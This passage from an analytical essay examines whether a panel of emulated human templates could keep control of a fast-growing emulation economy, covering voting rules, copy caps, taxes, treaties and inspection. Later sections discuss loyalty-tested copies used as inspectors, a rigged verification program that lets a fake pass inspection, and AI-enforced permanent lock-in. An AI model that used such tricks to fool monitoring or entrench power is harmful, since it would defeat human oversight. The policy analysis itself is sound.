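| After 10 years | 30% | 23% | 96.7% |

If Hanson's era ends after a year or two, this much extra spending hardly matters to a panel that starts with nearly everything. A management fee of 1% a month would have the same effect as the extra spending, as would a property tax of 1% a month that only the panel pays.

Poor forecasting can cost more. Suppose a new chip design comes out every month and has a 50% chance of working. The rivals know this, but the panel thinks the chance is 60%. In Blume and Easley's simplest example, people divide their savings between bets on the possible outcomes in proportion to how likely they think each one is. When a design works, the panel's wealth relative to its rivals' rises by a fifth, because it bet 60% of its savings on success and they bet 50%. When a design fails, the panel's relative wealth falls by a fifth. After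 one success and one failure, the panel has 96% of the relative wealth it started with.

If half the designs work, the panel's wealth falls to 61% of its rivals' after two years and 9% after ten. The panel could offset its bad forecasts by spending about two percentage points less of its wealth each month than its rivals do. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, found that among equally patient people, accurate forecasters prosper and drive out the rest.

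These results carry over imperfectly to an emulation economy. Blume and Easley assume that total resources never exceed a fixed limit, whereas Hanson's economy doubles every month. Kogan, Ross and colleagues found that even without such a limit, the market eliminates poor forecasters if relative risk aversion, a standard measure of how much people dislike risk, is bounded. They also found that the result does not extend much beyond this condition. Relative risk aversion is bounded in the chip design example.

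Markets may also be incomplete, and then good judgment can be a disadvantage. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, describe a case in which overoptimistic investors push up the price of an asset. Sensible people see that it is a bad buy, so they spend more now and save so little that they eventually disappear from the market. If elite clans bid too much for computers, a prudent panel might lose its share in this way.

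Complete markets have a drawback too, since they let people bet away everything they own. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to judge markets when people hold different beliefs, and describes circumstances that would favor restrictions such as borrowing limits. A panel of ordinary people trading against the world's best investors would be a good candidate for such restrictions.

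Even a cautious trust fund could fail. Blume and Easley discuss a 1999 paper by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner about firms that maximize the expected value of their dividends. Such a firm never keeps more than a certain amount in reserve, so a long enough run of losses eventually bankrupts it. The panel's fund would face the same danger if it paid its members everything above a fixed reserve.

### Humans as retirees or as owners

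In a passage of his book that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson repeats his 1994 forecast that biological humans will grow richer but their share of total wealth will shrink. He expects humans to start out owning everything the new economy grows from and to live like retirees on real estate, stocks, bonds and patents. But he expects them to invest less skillfully than emulations, pay less attention to their investments and spend more of the income from them.

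Panel members are emulations, so they could run as fast as everyone else and keep up with the news. But Hanson pointed out in 1994 that interest rates would seem lower to fast minds, which makes saving less attractive. If wealth doubles every calendar month, a member running at a thousand times human speed sees their wealth grow by only about 0.8% per subjective year.

Suppose this member spends 1% of his wealth per subjective year, which most people today would call thrifty. He gets poorer every month even though the economy is doubling. After two calendar years, a rival who spent nothing would be over 500 million times as rich.

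A panel member running at human speed would find it much easier to save, because he would see his money double every month. But each night he would sleep through what his fund manager experienced as most of a year. The panel will therefore struggle to be both patient enough to save and attentive enough to oversee its money.

Caplan disagreed with Hanson's forecast that the human share of wealth would shrink. In Caplan's scenario, "Humans own ems, ems own nothing." Emulated workers can't accumulate wealth if they have no right to own it, so humans as a group keep everything however badly they invest. Caplan compared these human owners to CEOs, who don't have time to follow the details of their firms but are ultimately in control. An impatient human could still lose wealth to a patient one, but not to an emulated clan.

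Under Caplan's rule, the members of a panel of templates could not be humanity's representative owners, because they are emulations too and would be property. Any representative owners would have to be people who had never been scanned.

### Three ways to count votes

Suppose the elite clan has a million copies and each of the other 999 templates has only one running emulation. A clan's power over the government then depends almost entirely on how the law counts votes.

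| Voting rule | Elite clan's share | Share of the other 999 together |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per emulation | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Votes weighted by speed, with the elite copies at 1,000 times human speed and the others at human speed | 99.9999% | 0.0001% |
| Votes weighted by speed, with the elite copies at human speed and the others at 1,000 times human speed | 50.03% | 49.97% |
| One vote per template | 0.1% | 99.9% |

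One vote per emulation would be easy to abuse. If all 1,000 templates started with one emulation each, any one of them could get a majority by running 999 extra copies while the polls were open. At $12 an hour, this would cost about $12,000.

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) concludes that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the production of such minds. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) points out that a supermajority of digital minds would also control public payments and the system of property itself. An elite clan with 99.9% of the vote could legally tax away the panel's computers.

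*Ideas wanted*, a LessWrong discussion of democracy among emulations, includes a reasonable argument for weighting votes by speed, the rule Hanson prefers. An emulation running at ten times human speed lives through 40 subjective years during a government's four-year term.

Speed costs money, so this rule could help the panel while it remained rich. In the third row of the table, the other 999 run fast enough to hold almost half the vote against a million copies. To do that, they would have to use almost half of all the running hardware for their own thinking, and they would earn no rent from it.

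The monitoring Hanson warned about would be intrusive because emulations can change speed by moving to other hardware. Officials would have to know what was running on every private computer, and for how long. Otherwise a clan could rent fast machines for election day. Bostrom and Shulman suggest using a digital mind as an inspector that examines everything, reports only whether someone has broken the law and then discards the memory, but the panel would still have to trust whoever supplied it.

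One vote per template removes the incentive to make copies for an election. Participants in the *Superintelligence 18* reading group proposed a similar "citizen unit" made up of everyone copied from the same person. Each unit would have a fixed number of votes and a basic income, and would have to support its own copies. *Ideas wanted* describes another version that splits a person's vote with each new copy, so the total stays the same and election results change only when someone changes their mind.

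The obvious objection is that the rule treats a million people as one. Budi's vote would count as much as the combined votes of a million copies of the elite lawyer, even though those copies may have led separate lives for centuries. Some copies will disagree with their clan and want to leave it. If the law gives a full vote to each copy that leaves, clans can gain votes by staging disagreements. If it doesn't, each dissenter still has only a millionth of a vote.

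Shulman and Bostrom accept that two minds with the same abilities and experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. But they think unequal political rights may still be defensible. They ask what we would accept for ourselves. If humans could duplicate themselves at will, we would probably change the constitution so that elections didn't go to whoever could afford the most clones, perhaps by making people share their vote with their duplicates.

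This is a good argument for stopping clans from buying elections with new copies, but a weaker one for making a million long-established people share one vote forever.

### How long the panel would stay in control

Even with 99.9% of the vote, the other templates might not keep power for long. The elite clan has one vote in 1,000 and needs 500 more for a majority. Running an emulation at human speed costs about $105,000 a year, so the clan could offer to support 500 members for about $53 million a year in exchange for their votes. A million copies working around the clock, each making a profit of 42 cents an hour, would earn that in a little over five days. Members who still owned a thousandth of the economy would not need the money, but those who had spent or lost their capital might well accept.

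The panel would also depend on officials who were not chosen to represent anyone. It would hire ministers, tax inspectors and judges for ability, as employers do, and most would come from a few clans. If the panel met for one day at human speed, officials running at a thousand times that speed would have almost three years to prepare what it would hear.

Hanson expects emulations to trust their clans more than we trust our families, and thinks clan nepotism would be a bigger problem than family nepotism is now. Suppose an official, an auditor and a judge each have a 10% chance of putting the elite clan's interests ahead of the panel's. All three would do so in one case in 1,000 if they decide independently, but in one case in ten if they are copies of the same person and always decide alike.

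The panel could hire its auditors from a rival clan or give the most sensitive posts to its own members. A member needs about twice as much hardware to do the same work, but that expense is trivial for a few thousand posts. Using members may not help, though, if they can't follow what the officials are doing. Rival clans are a better check as long as they stay rivals, and Hanson expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate politics.

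### What would make expropriation likely

Hanson argued in 1994 that owners have less to fear from uploads than it seems. He noted that short people could kill all the tall people tonight but don't, partly because some of their best friends are tall and partly because another group might be next. In his book he argues similarly that we don't seize retirees' property because doing so would threaten the legal and financial systems that protect everyone else's. The elite clans would need those systems too, since they rely on contracts to recover the cost of training.

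Hanson also said this protection can fail, because violence is more common between groups that live apart, and slaves and segregated classes have often rebelled. He therefore advised against taxing uploads very heavily, treating them as property or sending them away to space. A panel that owned all the hardware, did no work and rarely met its tenants would be a segregated class of the kind he warned about. Caplan thinks that on Hanson's own assumptions, peace between humans and emulations would end within a calendar year or two.

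The speed of the economy makes the danger harder to judge. Bostrom and Shulman note that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property continued at their historical rate, but on digital timescales, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them to live a normal human lifespan.

Suppose a society has one such upheaval every 200 years. If upheavals depend on how much time the inhabitants experience, a society running at a thousand times human speed would have ten in two calendar years. If they depend on economic growth, the 24 monthly doublings in that time correspond to about 360 years of growth at today's rate, which suggests about two upheavals. If each upheaval has a 10% chance of wiping out the panel's property, the panel has about a 35% chance of keeping it through ten upheavals and an 81% chance through two.

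Clans also have more reason to seize the panel's property when the panel owns a larger share of all capital. If it owns 99%, clans that take it over become 100 times as rich. If it owns 0.01%, they gain almost nothing and would be foolish to risk their own contracts for it. A panel that owns enough to represent humanity in the economy therefore also gives clans the most reason to seize its property.

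Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which humans keep 0.01% of all resources and digital minds get the rest. They think ordinary people might find this at least 90% as good as having everything, because the total would be so large. In an economy that doubled every month for two years, 0.01% would be worth about 1,700 times the economy at the start. The panel's members could live extremely well on that, but they would no longer control the economy.

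Someone would still have to protect even a small share. Shulman and Bostrom propose creating a large majority of contented digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement, though they admit that designing minds to consent might be objectionable in itself. Nobody knows how to redesign emulations, so the organizers would instead have to choose templates who were likely to keep the bargain, without knowing how those people would feel about it after centuries of paying rent.

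## Rules that could keep a representative panel in place

As long as the panel, or the governments that set it up, can still make laws, they can restrict scanning, copying or hiring. To keep every member in work, these rules would have to hold back outsiders who are better than anyone on the panel and stop the panel's best members from taking the other members' jobs. The rules would also have to cost little enough that territories without them don't soon outgrow the territories that have them.

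### Banning new scans

A ban on scanning anyone outside the panel restricts outsiders but not Ana. If everyone obeyed it, emulations would also do only about half as much work on the same computers, because the world's best workers are about 2.1 times as productive as the panel's best.

Anyone who breaks the ban gains that difference. A firm that secretly scans a better tax lawyer can run her for $12 an hour and get work that would cost about $25 from Ana. The firm would have trouble hiding the scan, which needs a lot of specialized equipment and, at least at first, destroys the scanned person's brain. It could more easily hide a file smuggled in from abroad.

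Inspectors could still check where each mind came from. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save an archive copy every five subjective minutes, and would want reliable records of their copying history. The law could require every worker to have a chain of saved states leading back to one of the 1,000 registered scans, so a mind from any other scan would need a forged chain to pass inspection.

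### Capping copies

A limit on the number of copies per template is easy to get around, because one copy running at a thousand times human speed does the work of a thousand copies at human speed. The rule would have to cap the total computing time used by each template's copies instead. The cap would also have to be a percentage, since a fixed amount would soon be a tiny share of a growing economy.

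A 1% cap on each clan's share of the work would guarantee jobs for only 100 clans. A 0.1% cap would keep all 1,000 panel members in work, but only if the law also banned outsiders.

If scanning stayed open, the 0.1% cap would reduce output only slightly but would not help the panel. Suppose the economy has 300 equally large tasks, each with a different best worker. Employers would have to use the four best people in the world at each task instead of one. With Hanson's figures, this would reduce output by about 3%, because the runners-up are nearly as good as the leader. Those runners-up would get the extra jobs, and Budi would still have none.

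The leading clan in each task would gain most by evading the cap. It could pass its copies off as another clan's, though copying records might reveal this, or it could run them on hidden computers. Hanson expects most emulations to live in a few dense cities where cooling pipes fill roughly half the space, so officials could look for hidden computers by finding buildings that need more cooling than their declared computers would. Cooling needs would indicate how much computing a building does, but not whose copies it runs.

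### Reserving jobs

A quota could hold back both outsiders and Ana, but only if it reserved jobs for each panel member separately. If it reserved them for the panel as a whole, Ana's clan could take them all.

Employers could evade the quota by running Budi on a computer but giving him no work while a copy of Ana did his audits. Inspectors would therefore have to check his work as well as his presence. They could give another copy of Budi the same invoices and see whether he produced a similar audit.

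How much output the economy loses depends on how the law defines a job. Suppose panel members do half as much as elite workers on the same hardware, and the quota gives them half the jobs. If that means half the computers, 100 computers produce as much as 75 running only elite workers, a loss of 25%. If it means half of all the audits and contracts, panel members need about 67 of the 100 computers to do their half. Total output then equals that of about 67 computers running only elite workers, a loss of 33%.

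Suppose that people reinvest all output in new computers and that an economy without the quota doubles every month. With 25% less output, the economy with the quota grows at a 25% lower rate and takes 40 days to double instead of 30. If the two economies start at the same size, the one without the quota is eight times as large after a year and 64 times as large after two.

Running costs would widen the gap. Suppose half of the unrestricted economy's output pays for power, cooling and replacing worn-out machines. These costs stay the same when the quota cuts output by 25%, so the restricted economy has only half as much left to invest. The economy without the quota would be 64 times as large after just one year. The gap would be narrower if output depended heavily on things besides emulated labor, such as mines and factories.

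### Subsidies and taxes

A wage subsidy would leave employers free to choose whom they hire. If Ana competes with the world's best tax lawyer, her wages cover 48% of her hardware cost, and she needs a subsidy of about $6.24 an hour to cover the rest. An average panel member's wages cover 22%, which leaves about $9.36 an hour to subsidize.

Paying everyone on the panel the same amount would hold back outsiders, but Ana's clan would still displace Budi's. Less productive members would need larger payments, so clans could gain by pretending to be less able than they were. Officials might catch them with hidden tests. Hanson expects emulations to agree to spend some time in simulations they can't tell apart from reality while inside.

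The government would also have to limit how many workers in each clan received the subsidy. Bostrom (2004) points out in *The Future of Human Evolution* that a program guaranteeing an income to uploads who could copy themselves freely would soon go bankrupt. A million extra copies of Ana at $6.24 an hour would cost about $55 billion a year.

A tax on highly copied clans could hold back both Ana and the outsiders if the rate rose with a clan's total computing time. The tax would have to be large. The world's best tax lawyer, who pays $12 an hour for hardware, would have to pay another $13.20 an hour in tax to cost as much per contract as Ana.

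Bostrom prefers taxes and subsidies to bans because a tax still lets people use the taxed thing where it is most valuable. Workers differ much less in some jobs than in others. At the spread measured among grocery cashiers, the panel's best worker covers 79% of her hardware cost, so a tax of about 27% on elite clans would be enough to keep her employed. Elite researchers have a much larger lead, so they would keep working despite the tax. If half of all work were like a cashier's, the tax would reduce output by about 10%. Keeping average panel members in those jobs as well would take a tax of about 60% and reduce output by about 19%.

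Hanson also preferred taxing copies to forbidding them. But he noted in 1994 that such a tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich, if each copy counts as a person. Budi might own a thousandth of the world's computers, while the copies paying the tax would earn little more than the cost of their hardware.

The copies could not bear much of the tax, since each has only about 42 cents an hour to spare. Their clan would make fewer copies until clients paid more or hardware became cheaper, so most of the money would come from clients and hardware owners.

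The simplest way for a clan to avoid the tax would be to run its copies in a country without it and send the finished work home, saving $13.20 an hour per copy. The government would therefore have to tax imported work too, and inspectors could not easily check who had done that work.

### Competition from other territories

Rules like these might also fail because territories without them grow faster. In Shulman's version of this argument, economies double every few weeks, and a country that allows the most productive kinds of copying soon has most of the world's economic and military power. Other countries might abandon their rules to keep up. If they didn't, the leading country might disarm them.

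Shulman doubts that the threat of retaliation would protect the slower countries. He imagines an attacker that destroys the other side but loses 90% of its own population. This would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but emulations who accept deletion as routine could replace the lost copies as soon as they had built new hardware.

How quickly a country would fall behind depends on how much its rules reduce its output. In the table, a holdout without the rules starts with 1% of the world economy and doubles every month, while everyone else grows more slowly. As in the simplest case above, a rule is assumed to slow growth by the same percentage as it reduces output.

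| Example | Growth under the rule | Holdout's share after 1 year | Holdout's share after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% cap with open scanning | 3% slower | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Tax that keeps the panel's best in cashier-like jobs | 10% slower | 2.3% | 5% |
| Tax that keeps average members in those jobs too | 19% slower | 5% | 19% |
| Quota of half the computers | 25% slower | 7% | 39% |
| The same quota with high running costs | 50% slower | 39% | 98% |

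Since Hanson expects the era to last only a year or two, cheap rules could survive even if a small group refused to follow them. But the cheapest rule in the table doesn't protect the panel at all. The taxes would protect some members, but mostly in jobs where talent matters least. A quota that gave the panel half of all work might not last two years.

### Trade, hardware and treaties

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines a similar argument about a country that leads in AI. Countries growing at the same exponential rate keep the same shares of the world economy, but if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, larger economies gain share. In the simplest version, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its output. A treaty bloc with 99% of the world economy would then grow about 74 times as fast as the holdout, even with a quota that reduced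 the bloc's output by a quarter, and the holdout would never catch up.

Trade makes this less clear, because the holdout could share in the bloc's growth by trading with it. The bloc could refuse to trade, but its individual firms would want the holdout's cheap contracts. If the bloc did buy from the holdout, panel members could lose their jobs to imports even though every employer in the bloc obeyed the quota.

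Forethought thinks countries that fall behind might catch up by copying the leader's technology. That would not help much here, because the holdout's main advantage would be its choice of workers. The bloc could copy those workers too, but that would break its own rule.

Controlling hardware might work better. No country today could make advanced chips alone without a large loss of productivity. Forethought suggests, as a hypothetical, that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. But an economy that doubles every month would recover in about seven weeks, once it could make everything itself. An embargo would therefore have to stop the holdout from building its own chip factories, which is easiest before it has large numbers of emulated engineers.

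Countries can sometimes solve such problems by agreement. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes how fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing in the 1970s. They limited the number of licenses, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved along one spot each day. They enforced the system themselves, and could see when another boat was in their spot. Governments would find a similar agreement harder to enforce because they can't see what is running on computers abroad.

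Assadi also discusses a proposal that countries signing a treaty should put large sums in escrow and lose them if they cheat. In an emulation economy the deposit would have to grow. If a country deposited 10% of its annual output, six months later the money would equal less than 0.2% of its annual output at that time. A deposit of shares in the country's own companies might keep its value better.

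A country could also fall far behind economically and still keep its rules at home. Assadi notes that North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it much more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence. A well-armed country might protect its panel in the same way, although Shulman's example suggests that weapons would deter some emulations less than they deter humans. Even if the panel survived there, most of the world's workers would live in other countries.

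### The case for a singleton

Bostrom argues that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could reliably stop this kind of selection. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers or even a shared moral code that ensured its own enforcement, and it could leave most people's lives alone.

He starts by supposing that competition favors minds that only work over minds that enjoy life. Preventing work-only minds from arising would not be enough, because some people alive today would already copy themselves freely and give up leisure to get ahead, and it is hard to see an ethical way of removing them. So society would have to change what competition rewards, for example through taxes and subsidies.

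But a country that adopted such rules would become less productive, and competition between countries would then push it toward the dominant templates, as competition between individuals had before. Some countries might drop their rules once they expected to fall behind, well before anyone overtook them. A singleton would not face this pressure because it would have no rivals.

The same reasoning applies to a panel whose members are expensive to keep employed, and it is most convincing when the rule is costly or the era is long. If a holdout started with 1% of the world economy and everyone else's growth rate was only 3% lower, as in the first row of the table, the holdout would take about 18 years to reach half. Bostrom expects selection among uploads to be fast, but it may not be fast for every rule.

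Assadi thinks any of three conditions might be enough: a world government, strong cooperation among states, or weapons that favor defense so much that states can safely ignore their competitors. If competition is certain to shape the future when all three are missing, then:

**chance that competition shapes the future ≥ chance that all three are missing**

Someone who gives each condition a 70% chance of being missing, given that the previous ones are missing too, should put the chance of such a future at 34% or more. Assadi argues that people need to be very confident about at least one of the conditions to dismiss the danger, but does not defend any particular number.

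### Enforcement by identical copies

Hanson doubts that anyone could easily manage the surveillance needed to regulate copying worldwide. Shulman's answer would be that a government could staff its police, army and bureaucracy with short-lived copies of one emulation, using the same loyalty tests and saved states as a superorganism. The copies could enforce a constitution, and there could be as many as one for each of the other residents.

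Assigning an inspector to watch each person would cost more than the quota. If inspectors ran as fast as the people they watched, half of all the computers running emulations would be used only for inspection.

Random checks would be much cheaper and would catch most large-scale cheating. Suppose inspectors check 1% of emulations each day, and a clan runs 100 illegal copies. The clan has a 37% chance of going undetected on the first day and less than one chance in 1,000 of going undetected for a week. A clan with one illegal copy could easily escape detection for months, but one copy hardly affects anyone's share of jobs. The hard part would be finding every computer. Hanson warned in 1994 that even a world government might miss covert copying, since people could use cryptography to hide it.

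For countries that don't trust each other, Shulman suggests joint inspection teams of copies from each government. The teams would work inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering, and each member could raise the alarm independently. They could send only short, public messages, which would make it hard to smuggle out secrets. Regularly restoring them to their saved states would also make them forget anything that could help one country attack another.

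The program itself would be a weak point. Assadi describes a 2015 contest to write code for a nuclear disarmament test that looked harmless but cheated. The winning program changed how much data the test analyzed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country could then get credit for dismantling weapons it still had. A similar trick could make Ana's millionth copy look like Budi.

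Inspectors who never change cannot learn from experience, so a clan that found a lie one of them believed could tell the same lie to all of them the next morning. The government could update the saved state they are run from, but it would then have to test the new version's loyalty.

Hanson made a broader objection on Overcoming Bias. Species and organizations often achieve a lot of loyalty within small groups such as teams, but much less within a nation. Parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, and finding and correcting the resulting differences in values may take a lot of effort. Even people with identical values can coordinate badly. He thinks emulations might form somewhat larger organizations than we do, but sees no reason to expect them to unite the whole world.

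This objection is stronger against Shulman's singleton than against his inspectors. The inspectors have the narrow job of checking whether a computer is running a registered clan, and they don't need to agree about much else. But they do need someone to give them orders, and the joint teams need governments that want the treaty to work.

### The risk of permanent tyranny

Shulman acknowledges that the same methods could enforce an appalling and permanent totalitarianism. A regime today can't be sure that its supporters will stay loyal, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that it could be much surer of AI supporters. An emulated soldier who is willing to fire on a crowd today will probably be just as willing in a hundred years if she is restored from the same saved state.

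Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that institutions run by advanced AI could pursue fixed values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Such an institution would need the backing of most of the world's economic and military power at the start. Error correction could then preserve its values almost perfectly. For example, if three stored copies each have an independent 1% chance of an error at a given position, at least two will be wrong there only about 0.03% of the time. An institution could protect a saved emulation in the same way.

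In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post about a book by the philosopher Will MacAskill, Hanson replies that immortality does not make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members by centuries, yet their values often change. Software can last forever too, but it tends to stop working well as everything around it changes. A perfect copy of an old constitution might also be hard to apply to an economy its writers never imagined.

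Hanson is more worried about the powers people would create to prevent bad outcomes. He expects values to converge faster if a central authority limits competition than if competition continues. MacAskill himself describes the paradox that we may need to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. A treaty protecting the panel would be one such institution. If its inspectors could keep the panel in place forever, they could also keep it there long after humanity wanted a different one.

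An expiry date would help only if the inspectors obeyed it. The organizers could store the inspectors' saved states with several rival governments and require a new vote before anyone made more copies. But whoever controlled the existing copies might refuse to stop running them.

### Whether to delay emulation

Governments might want to postpone the first scans until they agree on rules. Hanson warned in 1994 that delay would make the result more unequal, because computers would keep getting cheaper. Suppose the hardware for one working career costs $3.2 million today and its price halves every two years. An investor with $10 billion could make about 3,100 copies of the first person scanned. After a ten-year delay, the same money would pay for 100,000 copies, and the first clan could fill far more jobs before a second one arrived.

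He also expected a delayed transition to be more sudden, because the supporting technologies would be more mature. He thought this suddenness would increase the risk of war and unrest. He concluded that speeding up research on uploading might be fairer.

This warning applies fully if the delay ends with unrestricted copying, but much less if governments use the time to build rules that work. If they scanned all 1,000 panel members together and capped each clan's share of computing time, cheaper hardware would let every clan grow without giving any clan a lead. A delay could even make the start fairer if scanning became cheaper too, since the organizers could then afford to scan everyone at about the same time.

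But if the rules failed, the delay would make the failure worse, because a holdout or a hidden clan could grow faster on the cheaper hardware, and inspectors would have to find smaller machines. A country that delayed alone would also let another country choose the first templates.

Negotiating a cap before the first scan is safer than waiting until after it. The world would change little during a year of treaty talks held before the scan. If the talks began afterward, the economy could be 4,096 times as large by the time they ended, and the clans with the most to lose from a cap would have had a thousand subjective years to prepare their case against it.
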